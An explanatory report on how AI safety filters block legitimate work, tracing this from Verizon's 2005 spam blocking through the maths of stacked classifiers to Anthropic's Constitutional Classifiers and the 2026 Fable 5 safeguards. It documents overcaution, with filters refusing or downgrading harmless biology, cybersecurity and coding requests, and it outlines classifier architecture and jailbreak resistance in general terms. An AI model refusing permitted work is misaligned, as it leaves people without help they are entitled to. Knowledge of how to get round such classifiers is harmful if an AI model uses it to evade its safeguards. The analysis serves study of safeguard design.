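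In a statement the following month, Verizon (2005) pointed out that 80 to 90% of all email was spam, and argued that any method of blocking it would stop or delay some legitimate mail. This is the reverse of the base-rate problem that AI filters face. When harmful items are common, a filter can have good precision even if it blocks every legitimate item. If 85% of the mail from some network is spam and a provider blocks all of it, the provider's precision is 85%, because 85% of the messages it blocks are spam. Its false positive rate for that network is 100%, because it also blocks every legitimate message.

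The blocking was probably even cruder than that defence implies. John Gartner and his colleagues checked several blocked European accounts against a well-known list of spammers and found none of them on it. A spokeswoman later denied that Verizon had designed the filters to target particular regions.

Senders often received bounces but misread them. Ashley Friedlein, who ran a consulting firm in London, assumed that his correspondents' inboxes were full, although some of his bounced messages were replies to mail they had sent him. In *Paternalism gone mad?*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, essexjan (2005) described mistaking the bounces for glitches until a web search turned up the real explanation. One person replied that only Verizon's own users seemed unaware of the blocking.

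Verizon told customers to phone technical support if they believed they were missing legitimate mail, but it had not told them about the block, so many would have had no reason to think any was missing. A spokesman also suggested that anyone waiting for something important from Europe "might want to make a phone call".

He said that such blocks normally ended within days. On 17 January, almost four weeks after this one began, a network operator wrote that his main server could reach Verizon again, "so only a month of email gone". In *Re: Verizon.net email fixed ?*, Corlett (2005) replied that Verizon's mail server was still not accepting connections from his own company's machines.

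Customers sued Verizon after its spam filters blocked legitimate email. Many small firms complained that they had lost business, according to Techdirt's *Details Come Out Concerning Lawsuits Over Verizon's Aggressive Email Filtering* (2005), and at least one person took Verizon to small claims court. In April 2006 Verizon and the lawyers for a class of its customers proposed a settlement. Under the terms reported in Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking*, customers who had missed legitimate mail could claim $3.50 for each affected month, up to $28 for mail from Asia and $21 for mail from Europe. The seven people who brought the cases would receive $1,000 each, and their lawyers $1.4 million.

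Verizon also agreed to change its filtering, though it kept the right to block a source for as long as a serious threat remained. Redmond Channel Partner's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006) quotes John Levine, co-author of a book on fighting spam, who thought Verizon had been too willing to lose real mail but had learned its lesson. Brian (2006), in *Verizon pays for spam blockade*, was more forgiving and argued that nobody guarantees email delivery and that people should blame the spammers. Spammers created the need for a filter, but Verizon chose to block whole networks without informing its customers.

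### Why lost mail is hard to trace

The harm from wrongly blocked mail is harder to count than the harm from McAfee's update, where the University of Michigan could count the disabled computers. A mail fault affects a few messages for each of many people, and the harm may not appear until an invoice goes unpaid or a customer stops replying. Microsoft eventually delivered the messages it had held, but too late for any deadline that had passed in the meantime.

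The Verizon settlement reflects this difficulty. It offered a flat monthly sum regardless of what the missing messages were worth, so someone who had lost a contract would receive the same as someone who had missed a holiday greeting. Customers could hardly have itemised messages they had never seen. The settlement covered only Verizon's customers, so Friedlein, who also lost messages but was on the other end of the correspondence, had no claim.

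People also tend to blame each other for a missing message. Capstone Technologies Group notes that customers who do not receive an expected email often assume the business is ignoring them, and it lists job offers among the messages that can disappear. If a filter quarantines an offer letter, the applicant may think the employer chose someone else, and the employer may think the applicant lost interest. Neither has a reason to check the quarantine unless one of them phones.

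## How do stacked filters work, and do their mistakes add up?

SpamAssassin adds up the results of many small tests and makes one decision about each message. The safeguards around an AI model make several decisions about the same request, at different moments and with different information. Whether their mistakes add up depends on what happens when a filter flags a request. If any filter can block the request on its own, each extra filter adds mistaken blocks. Requiring a second filter to confirm the first one's flag reduces them.

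### One request through the layers

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 why a login page keeps crashing, and attaches the server's log. The request can meet five safeguards:

| Layer | What it reads | What it produces | Who or what acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The question, the log and anything else the model will read | A score | Software passes the request on or blocks it |
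| The model's own training | The same material | An answer or a refusal | The programmer reads it |
| Output check | The answer as the model writes it | A running score | Software lets the answer continue or stops it |
| Filters on the fallback model | The same request, if Fable 5's filters blocked it | A score | Software delivers the weaker model's answer or blocks again |
| Later review | Stored traffic | Patterns that suggest misuse | Anthropic decides whether to respond |

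Besides the programmer's own words, the input check covers files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A suspicious line in the log could therefore cause a block even though the programmer never typed it. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, for biology, for attempts to copy the model, and for a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models.

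If the cybersecurity classifier flags the request, the software reruns it on Opus 4.8, and the conversation stays with Opus until the programmer switches back. Opus has its own filters. The programmer loses Fable 5's answer if any of Fable 5's checks flags the request, but gets no answer at all only if Opus also blocks or refuses it. Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. Customers who use the model through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

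A flag has no effect until other software acts on it, and that software can fail too. In a test of Anthropic's early classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found an error that let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Two ways to combine filters

When any filter can block, a harmless request gets through only if every filter passes it. If the filters make their mistakes independently, and their false positive rates are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, then

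combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Three filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together block 2.97% of them (1 − 0.99³). This is almost the full sum of 3%, because few requests set off two filters at once.

When a second filter has to confirm the first, the rates multiply:

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Two filters at 1% each then block only 0.01% of harmless requests, or one in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to the harmful requests that the filters catch, and there it works in the opposite direction. Suppose each filter catches 80% of harmful requests:

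| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1% | 80% |
| Three filters, any of which can block | 2.97% | 99.2% |
| Two filters that must agree | 0.01% | 64% |

Companies stack filters to get the 99.2% catch rate. Requiring filters to agree before blocking a request looks like a poor tradeoff in this table only because both filters have the same settings. A first filter that cannot block anything by itself can be set to flag many more requests. If it flags 10% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, and the second filter stays as it was, the pair catches 79% of harmful requests, nearly as many as the second filter alone, and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, a tenth as many.

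### When filters make the same mistakes

Two filters trained on similar examples will often stumble over the same harmless request. A history student's question about nerve gas might alarm both. Let c be the chance that the second filter flags a harmless request that the first has already flagged. Then

both flag it = f₁ × c

at least one flags it = f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × c

If the filters' mistakes are independent, c is no higher than the second filter's overall rate, f₂. Suppose instead that both filters flag 1% of harmless requests and c is 50%. If both must agree to block a request, they block 0.5% of harmless requests, fifty times the 0.01% expected under independence. If either can block, they block 1.5% instead of 1.99%. Shared mistakes therefore remove much of the benefit of requiring agreement, but slightly reduce false positives when either filter can block.

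Filters for different subjects are closer to the other extreme. A question that wrongly sets off a biology classifier will rarely also set off a cybersecurity classifier, so their false positive rates add.

Filters can also miss the same attacks. An attack that gets past one filter is more likely than usual to get past a similar one, so the 99.2% in the table is too high for filters that resemble each other.

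A company can also stop the mistakes from adding up by setting the filters' thresholds together. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Under such a limit, a company can add a filter without raising the total false positive rate, but it may have to make the existing filters more lenient.

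### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Sharma and colleagues stacked two classifiers, either of which could block on its own. One read the user's prompt and the other read only the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid.

The second filter added protection. The researchers replayed a sample of prompts that human testers had used against an earlier version. About 14% of the attacks succeeded with only the model's own safety training, 2% with an improved input classifier as well, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

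The study's two best-known results come from different systems. The first system was a prototype that testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. It also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. The researchers then wrote a much longer list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. This second system produced the 0.38% increase in refusals. It covered only chemical weapons, and it cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. In a public trial in February 2025, one participant found a single technique that Anthropic judged to work on all eight test questions.

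The false positive rate depended heavily on which subjects the constitution covered. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate with the narrower constitution.

The 0.38% is a rate per conversation, and according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the increase was not statistically significant. The 23.7% increase in computing over the unguarded model is an estimate. The researchers applied a cost per token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assumed that the classifiers would run efficiently.

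### Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in three steps. They first replaced the two separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look innocent on their own. In human testing, this classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries as the older pair. It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

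To offset that extra compute, the researchers added a less compute-intensive classifier in front, which checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the stronger classifier. A flag from the first stage led to a closer look instead of a refusal, so the first stage could flag harmless traffic without blocking it. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

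The last step was to replace the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake in a long answer, and one flag is enough to stop the rest of the answer. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not stop an answer. They also used a training method that heavily penalises confident false alarms.

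In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flags 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges is flagged. The second stage also has an easier task than a filter that reads all traffic, because more of what it reads is harmful. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the probe escalates nearly all of them, about one in 550 of the 55,000 escalated exchanges is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 across all traffic.

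The system takes a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Suppose positive scores indicate harm, negative scores indicate harmlessness, and the system flags any average above zero. If the probe gives an exchange +1 and the classifier gives it −3, the average is −0.8 and the exchange passes. If the probe gives it +4 instead, the average is +0.85 and the system flags it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. The second stage therefore can't always correct a very confident mistake by the probe.

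### What the new design improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
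| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The researchers report a 40-fold reduction in computing, from 150% to 3.5%, by comparing the final system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4, the final system needs roughly 1% as much computing as the model it guards.

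The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% counted conversations and the 0.05% counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The two systems also covered different subjects and used different thresholds. The rebuilt 2025 design is a fairer comparison. It refused 0.073% of production queries, so the improvement was closer to a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, but it was much cheaper to run.

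The table also hints that the two stages share some mistakes. The exchange classifier, which read all the traffic, refused 0.038% of queries. The two classifiers in sequence refused 0.036%, although the second saw only about a tenth of the traffic. If the two stages had flagged exchanges independently, the rate should have fallen roughly tenfold. The most likely explanation is that the first stage escalated nearly everything the second would have flagged anyway. The comparison is rough, because the two systems used different underlying models and some of the flags must have been correct. Still, it suggests that the second stage removed the first stage's false positives but still produced most of those it would have produced alone.

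A probe and a separate classifier should overlap less than two ordinary classifiers, since the probe reads the model's activations and the classifier reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two scores did agree less, but they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about misses than about false positives. On harmless scientific requests, the probe alone had a higher flag rate.

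The final system also did best in human testing. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This doesn't prove that the system is stronger than its immediate predecessors, because testers would have expected to find only about two vulnerabilities at the rate they found them in those systems.

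OpenAI has used a similar sequence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its fast first filter checks only whether the subject is a sensitive one, such as biology, and a second filter that uses more compute then judges the content. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an Understanding AI article written in the week of Fable 5's launch, describes an upgraded filtering system that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026.

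### How mistakes accumulate over long work

A rate that is tiny for one exchange can matter over a day's work. If each exchange has the same independent chance f of a false positive, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Number of exchanges | Chance of at least one block at 0.05% | Chance of at least one block at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
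| 100 | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

The right-hand column treats 0.38% as a rate per exchange for illustration. Sharma and colleagues measured it per conversation, so their result would mean a 32% chance over 100 conversations.

Long tasks require a filter with a much lower false positive rate. For an AI agent to have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 unsupervised exchanges without a mistaken block, the rate would need to be about one in 100,000, a fiftieth of 0.05%.

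Session length also affects how to interpret companies' own figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A 5% rate per session would correspond to about 0.5% of exchanges if every session had ten exchanges, but about 0.05% if every session had 100, so the rate per exchange can't be worked out from the published figure alone.

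Requests in a real session are not independent, because people tend to stay on one subject and earlier messages remain in the conversation. Anthropic warns users who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that the safeguards may trigger again while the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. Someone who continues without editing it may get several blocks from a single mistake.

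This kind of clustering changes who gets flagged, but not the average number of flags. In 10,000 sessions of 100 exchanges each, a flag rate of 0.05% produces about 500 flags. If they fall independently, about 488 sessions (4.9%) will have at least one. If they come in clusters of ten, each within a single session, only 50 sessions (0.5%) will be affected, but each of those users will be interrupted ten times.

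Differences between users have a similar effect. Suppose that 95% of users have a false positive rate of 0.01% and the other 5%, whose work is close to a forbidden subject, have a rate of 0.81%. The average is still 0.05%, but over 100 exchanges a user in the large group has a 1% chance of at least one mistaken block, while a user in the small group has a 56% chance. These rates are invented, but Sharma and colleagues did find that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on questions about chemistry than on general traffic.

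Some features of real sessions reduce the count. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus, so Fable 5's filters cannot flag it again unless the user switches back. Users also learn which phrases cause trouble and avoid them. But an agent reads more files and web pages, and each one is another chance for a false positive. The formula shows roughly how quickly small error rates add up, but it can't predict how often a particular person will be blocked.

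### The safety margin

The first stage of a cascade can flag requests on weak evidence, because its false positives only use computing time. With Fable 5, Anthropic also blocks requests on weak evidence at the stage where users lose the answer. It deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would block many more harmless requests.

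A wide margin catches more dangerous requests and also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for requests near the boundary of what the filter blocks. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was probably harmless.

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a technique that Anthropic puts in this class. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. If a company closes every leak into the margin, the margin will tend to grow and lose part of its value as a buffer. Whether so wide a margin is justified depends on how one weighs mistaken blocks against missed attacks.

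A wider margin does not always mean more false positives overall, because the classifier can improve at the same time. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic says the biology filters also have a margin. During launch week, when the biology filter was at its broadest, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus.

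### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity requests

Cybersecurity is where the margin matters most. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that its false positive rates were lowest for biology, model copying and language model development, which leaves cybersecurity as the least accurate of the four subjects. It tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. The table gives Anthropic's four categories in more detail:

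| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, testing the security of industrial controls | Block it until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
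| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying for a security certificate | Allow it; any blocks are probably false positives |

The first two categories differ in how much they help attackers and defenders. Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. Whether a high-risk activity does harm depends on who does it and with whose permission.

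Some permitted uses are very close to prohibited ones. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, while debugging it is prohibited. Both tasks may begin with the same file and a request to explain what it does.

The line between high and low risk also moves. Looking for software flaws is low-risk if other widely available models could find them and high-risk otherwise, so a request can become less risky when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also has to judge the request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. Two programmers could send the same request, "check this code for security problems", and one program might contain a beginner's mistake while the other contains a flaw that only a top expert would find. This is a good reason to expect errors near the line, however well Anthropic trains the classifier.

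Anthropic does not quantify the "large fraction" of low-risk requests that it blocks. Even a moderate fraction would often interrupt someone who makes such requests all day. If the filter had an independent 30% chance of blocking each one, a user who sent ten would have a 97% chance of at least one block. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the general model and invites organisations with legitimate work in those fields to apply for Mythos instead.

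## What do users lose when a safeguard blocks legitimate work?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote that in its early data "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". A biologist could still see a fallback in almost every session, because the filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) called the safeguards "overly conservative" and said Anthropic had thought this necessary.

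Depending on what happens after the flag, the biologist may get no answer or a weaker one, have a long task stop halfway, or lose access altogether.

### Harmless requests that Fable 5 flagged

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints for The Register the day after Fable 5 launched. The oddest came from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message of nearly every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". Anthropic's filters also check stored memory, so something besides the greeting may have triggered them, but Famulare said that Claude had not opened any files or used any tools before the switch.

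Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer". Business Insider also saw the model switch to Opus on basic questions about cancer. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Someone else asked Anthropic to let Fable 5 work on lab management software unrelated to research.

The blocks on the greeting and the résumé were false positives under any reading of Anthropic's policy. The blocks on the cancer questions were probably intended, because in June the company meant to block nearly all biology. An immunologist who wants an answer doesn't get one, whether the block was a mistake or intended.

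These anecdotes cannot show how often such blocks happened. People whose requests went through had no reason to post about it. Claburn asked Anthropic how many requests the model refused and got no immediate reply. He pointed out that with an estimated 18 to 30 million users, even a small percentage would produce a lot of complaints.

The launch reports also cover only a few days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Understanding AI reported that even before the suspension, the model was again answering the question "What is protein?" normally.

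### What independent testers could not measure

Professional testers produced firmer numbers, although the filters got in their way too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how four organisations dealt with Fable 5 in June:

| Tester | What went wrong | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions | Published a blended score |
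| Vals AI | Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions | Published scores with and without Opus's answers |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks | Scored the tasks that Opus had not touched separately |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Anthropic would store its private test questions for 30 days | Declined to run its verified tests |

Testers normally give every model the same questions and count the right answers, but a right answer from a test of Fable 5 could have come from Opus. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

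Leaving out the diverted tasks did not solve the problem, because they were not a random sample. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. Opus may have done worse because it is the weaker model, because it had to start partway through a task, or because those tasks were harder. Running the same tasks on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would be the natural check, but Anthropic had not released it to the public.

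Customers rely on these scores when they choose a model. A security company that picked Fable 5 for its high overall rank could have ended up paying for a model it mostly couldn't use. The scores can also go out of date even if no new model is released, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

### Refused answers and weaker answers

Vals AI's two sets of scores show how much more users lose when a model refuses a question than when another model answers it instead. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the pair came second among all the models tested. When Vals AI counted the refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

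The difference between the two scores means that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the test after Fable 5 had refused. A customer without a fallback would have lost those answers. The loss was small with the fallback because the score was 93.18%, so even a perfect Fable 5 could have added less than seven points. On the Vals Index, which combines tests of economically useful work, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 points, because few of those tasks were close to a forbidden subject.

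Science questions with known answers are fairly easy for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On broader work, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* puts Fable 5 roughly five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Vals Index and eight points ahead on a test of building working applications. Those gaps are a reasonable first guess at what a user loses on average when Opus does the work instead.

The cleanest comparison comes from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference between their scores should mostly reflect the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives results for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks that a model carries out on a computer:

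| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |

The stricter safeguards cut the model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5, a loss of about three-fifths. The test may involve more security-related work than most programmers do, in which case those programmers would lose less.

Programmers seem to have lost even more from the classifier that Anthropic added in July. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran its software engineering test on Fable 5 in June and again after the model returned. The score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, and Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over it fell by about half. Fable 5's scores on tasks from other professional services hardly changed.

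That drop is surprisingly large for a filter that sends blocked requests to Opus. If the filter had replaced Fable 5 with Opus on randomly chosen tasks, it would have needed to do so on about half of them to halve the lead. It may have switched models on fewer tasks, but on the ones where Fable 5 was furthest ahead, or the interruptions themselves may have caused part of the drop.

Some users lose the stronger model for a whole type of work. Fable 5's classifiers block the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Mythos 5 scores 84% to 93% on the test and Opus 4.8 scores 79% to 88%. A Fable 5 customer with similar work would therefore lose about five points while paying for a model capable of the higher score.

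### Interrupted work

A block can also come after the model has done part of the job. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on analyzing biological data and found that, on most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started the analysis. Typically, the model had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened an .h5ad file, a format biologists use for data on individual cells, so the data may have set off the filter when the request had not.

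At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,900 wasted tokens cost less than ten cents. The user's time is worth far more. If an unattended job stops at 11 p.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m., the user has lost nine hours, even if restarting it takes a minute.

Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists the ways this can go wrong. There is no account-wide setting, so the software has to include the fallback in every request. A "try again" button often builds its own request, and a programmer can easily forget to include the fallback there.

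An AI agent works by writing instructions to other programs, such as "save this file". If the filter stops the agent partway through an instruction, the other program can't read it. A developer who manages the fallback has to remove the broken instruction and Fable 5's private reasoning before Opus can continue, so Opus sees what Fable 5 wrote but not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's built-in fallback switches models and keeps the partial answer, but at launch it did not work for customers who reached Fable 5 through Microsoft or Google, or who submitted requests in large batches. If Opus was overloaded, the customer still got a refusal.

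When a job uses several agents and the filter flags one, only that agent moves to Opus. Suppose ten agents are each checking a chapter of a technical manual, and the chapter on passwords triggers the cybersecurity filter. Opus, the weaker model, then checks that chapter while Fable 5 checks the other nine, and the person reading the finished report may not realise that one chapter should be checked again.

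Tasks interrupted by a safeguard can still succeed with a fallback model. In Vals AI's September results, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model fell back to Opus on 23 of the 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the coding test. The score was 85.02% with those tasks counted normally and 79.03% with all of them counted as failures. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 completed tasks, so 16 of the 23 interrupted tasks succeeded.

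The 23 interrupted tasks had a success rate of 70%, compared with 86% for the 244 tasks that ran without interruption. If the interrupted tasks were no harder than the rest, about 20 of them would have succeeded without the interruption, so switching to the fallback lost about four successes out of 267 tasks. A customer without a fallback would have lost about 20.

These results all measure completed tasks. The evidence on lost hours and money is still anecdotal, and the record of AI safeguards contains no figure comparable to the University of Michigan's count of 8,000 disabled computers.

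### When a whole organisation loses access

A flag can also affect people who had nothing to do with the request. OpenAI monitors requests to the models it considers most capable in cybersecurity, including GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw a customer's access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate security work will sometimes be flagged.

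Many of these customers are companies that offer the model to their own users through an app. OpenAI asks each company to attach a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one user from another. This lets OpenAI cut off a single user, after human review and warnings. If a company doesn't attach the code, OpenAI may cut off the whole company.

Suppose a company sells a code-checking tool to 2,000 clients, and each client has a one in 10,000 chance per month of passing the threshold through legitimate work. That rate is invented, and OpenAI says only that it expects the checks to affect "a small portion of traffic". At that rate, the chance that at least one client passes the threshold in a given month is 18%. Without identifiers, all 2,000 could lose the tool. OpenAI's restriction lasts seven days, though a customer who thinks it is a mistake can ask OpenAI to restore access sooner.

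The rule has some logic, since OpenAI can't block one user if it can't tell the users apart. It resembles Verizon's decision to refuse mail from whole networks, but here the company between OpenAI and the users can prevent the problem by adding the codes. Its clients, who can't add the codes and may not know whether the company has, would lose the tool for a week because of a stranger's request.

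OpenAI applies an additional check to customers whose data it has agreed not to store. The check can block individual requests, and the error may arrive partway through an answer.

### Who bears the loss

Biologists lost the most at launch and still lose a lot. In August Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A biologist whose request falls back to Opus 5 can expect a weaker analysis, since LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 used more rigorous statistics than Opus 5 and avoided many of its reasoning errors.

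The evidence about clinicians is less direct. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, it said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks, which implies that the earlier filter had withheld some of that help. None of the published complaints describes harm to a patient. But a doctor who gets a slightly worse answer from Opus would have little way of knowing what Fable 5 might have added.

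Safeguards can block the tasks that make up a security defender's job. If a filter stops a defender from finding a flaw, everyone who uses the software remains exposed to it. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces this harm because that model can find many of the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed. The fallback helps less with work that needs Fable 5's full ability, which is also the work Anthropic most wants to stop attackers from doing.

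Fable 5's restrictions on some of the work involved in building advanced language models affect a much smaller group, machine-learning researchers. At first, the model applied these restrictions without telling users. Claburn cites Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the restrictions would affect almost a third of their traffic. Large laboratories probably produce more than their share, so the proportion would be lower, but still far above the overall 0.03%.

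These interventions also hurt Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. That is one founder's impression, and he gave no figures.

### Later models

Anthropic's filters interrupted people less often as the year went on. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected that model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It later reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. If both figures use the same baseline, Fable 5.1 would still interrupt users almost three times as often as Opus 5.

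Part of the improvement comes from a policy change. Both newer models are allowed to search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5's filters blocked. Anthropic describes this as the only difference between Opus 5's safeguards and Fable 5's. If so, a large majority of Fable 5's cybersecurity interventions must have affected people who were looking for flaws in source code or doing work that the classifier treated as similar. Much of that work would have been defensive, since attackers more often have to search finished programs without the source code.

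Blocked biology requests also now go to a better fallback model, Opus 5, which comes close to Fable 5 on many tests at half the price. On CursorBench, a coding test, its best score is within 0.5% of Fable 5's. Cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, so penetration testers have gained less from this change than biologists.

Nobody can yet say whether OpenAI's GPT-6 models interrupt legitimate work more or less often than Claude does. OpenAI switched off the surrounding filters when it tested how often GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests, so the results don't include interruptions by those filters. The phrase "a small portion of traffic" is too vague to compare with Anthropic's figures.

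### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to launching with a broad biology filter was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months" while it developed a more precise one. The revised filter arrived in early August, about eight weeks after the launch, which supports this claim.

The argument is strong for a biologist who wanted a single answer. If Anthropic had waited, she would have spent those eight weeks using Opus 4.8, the same model she got through the fallback, and people in other fields would have had to wait for the better model. The argument is weaker for someone whose task stopped halfway, because a job may go better on Opus throughout than with a change of models in the middle. Anthropic could have spared some of these users by warning them to start on Opus, and it now advises professional biologists on its help page not to use Fable 5.

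The July classifier differs because it took something away from programmers who were already using Fable 5. Anthropic worked closely with the US government to train the classifier while export controls kept the model offline. The alternative that month may have been a longer suspension, which would have hurt programmers far more than a ten-point drop on a test.

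## How do mistaken blocks affect trust, and does telling the user help?

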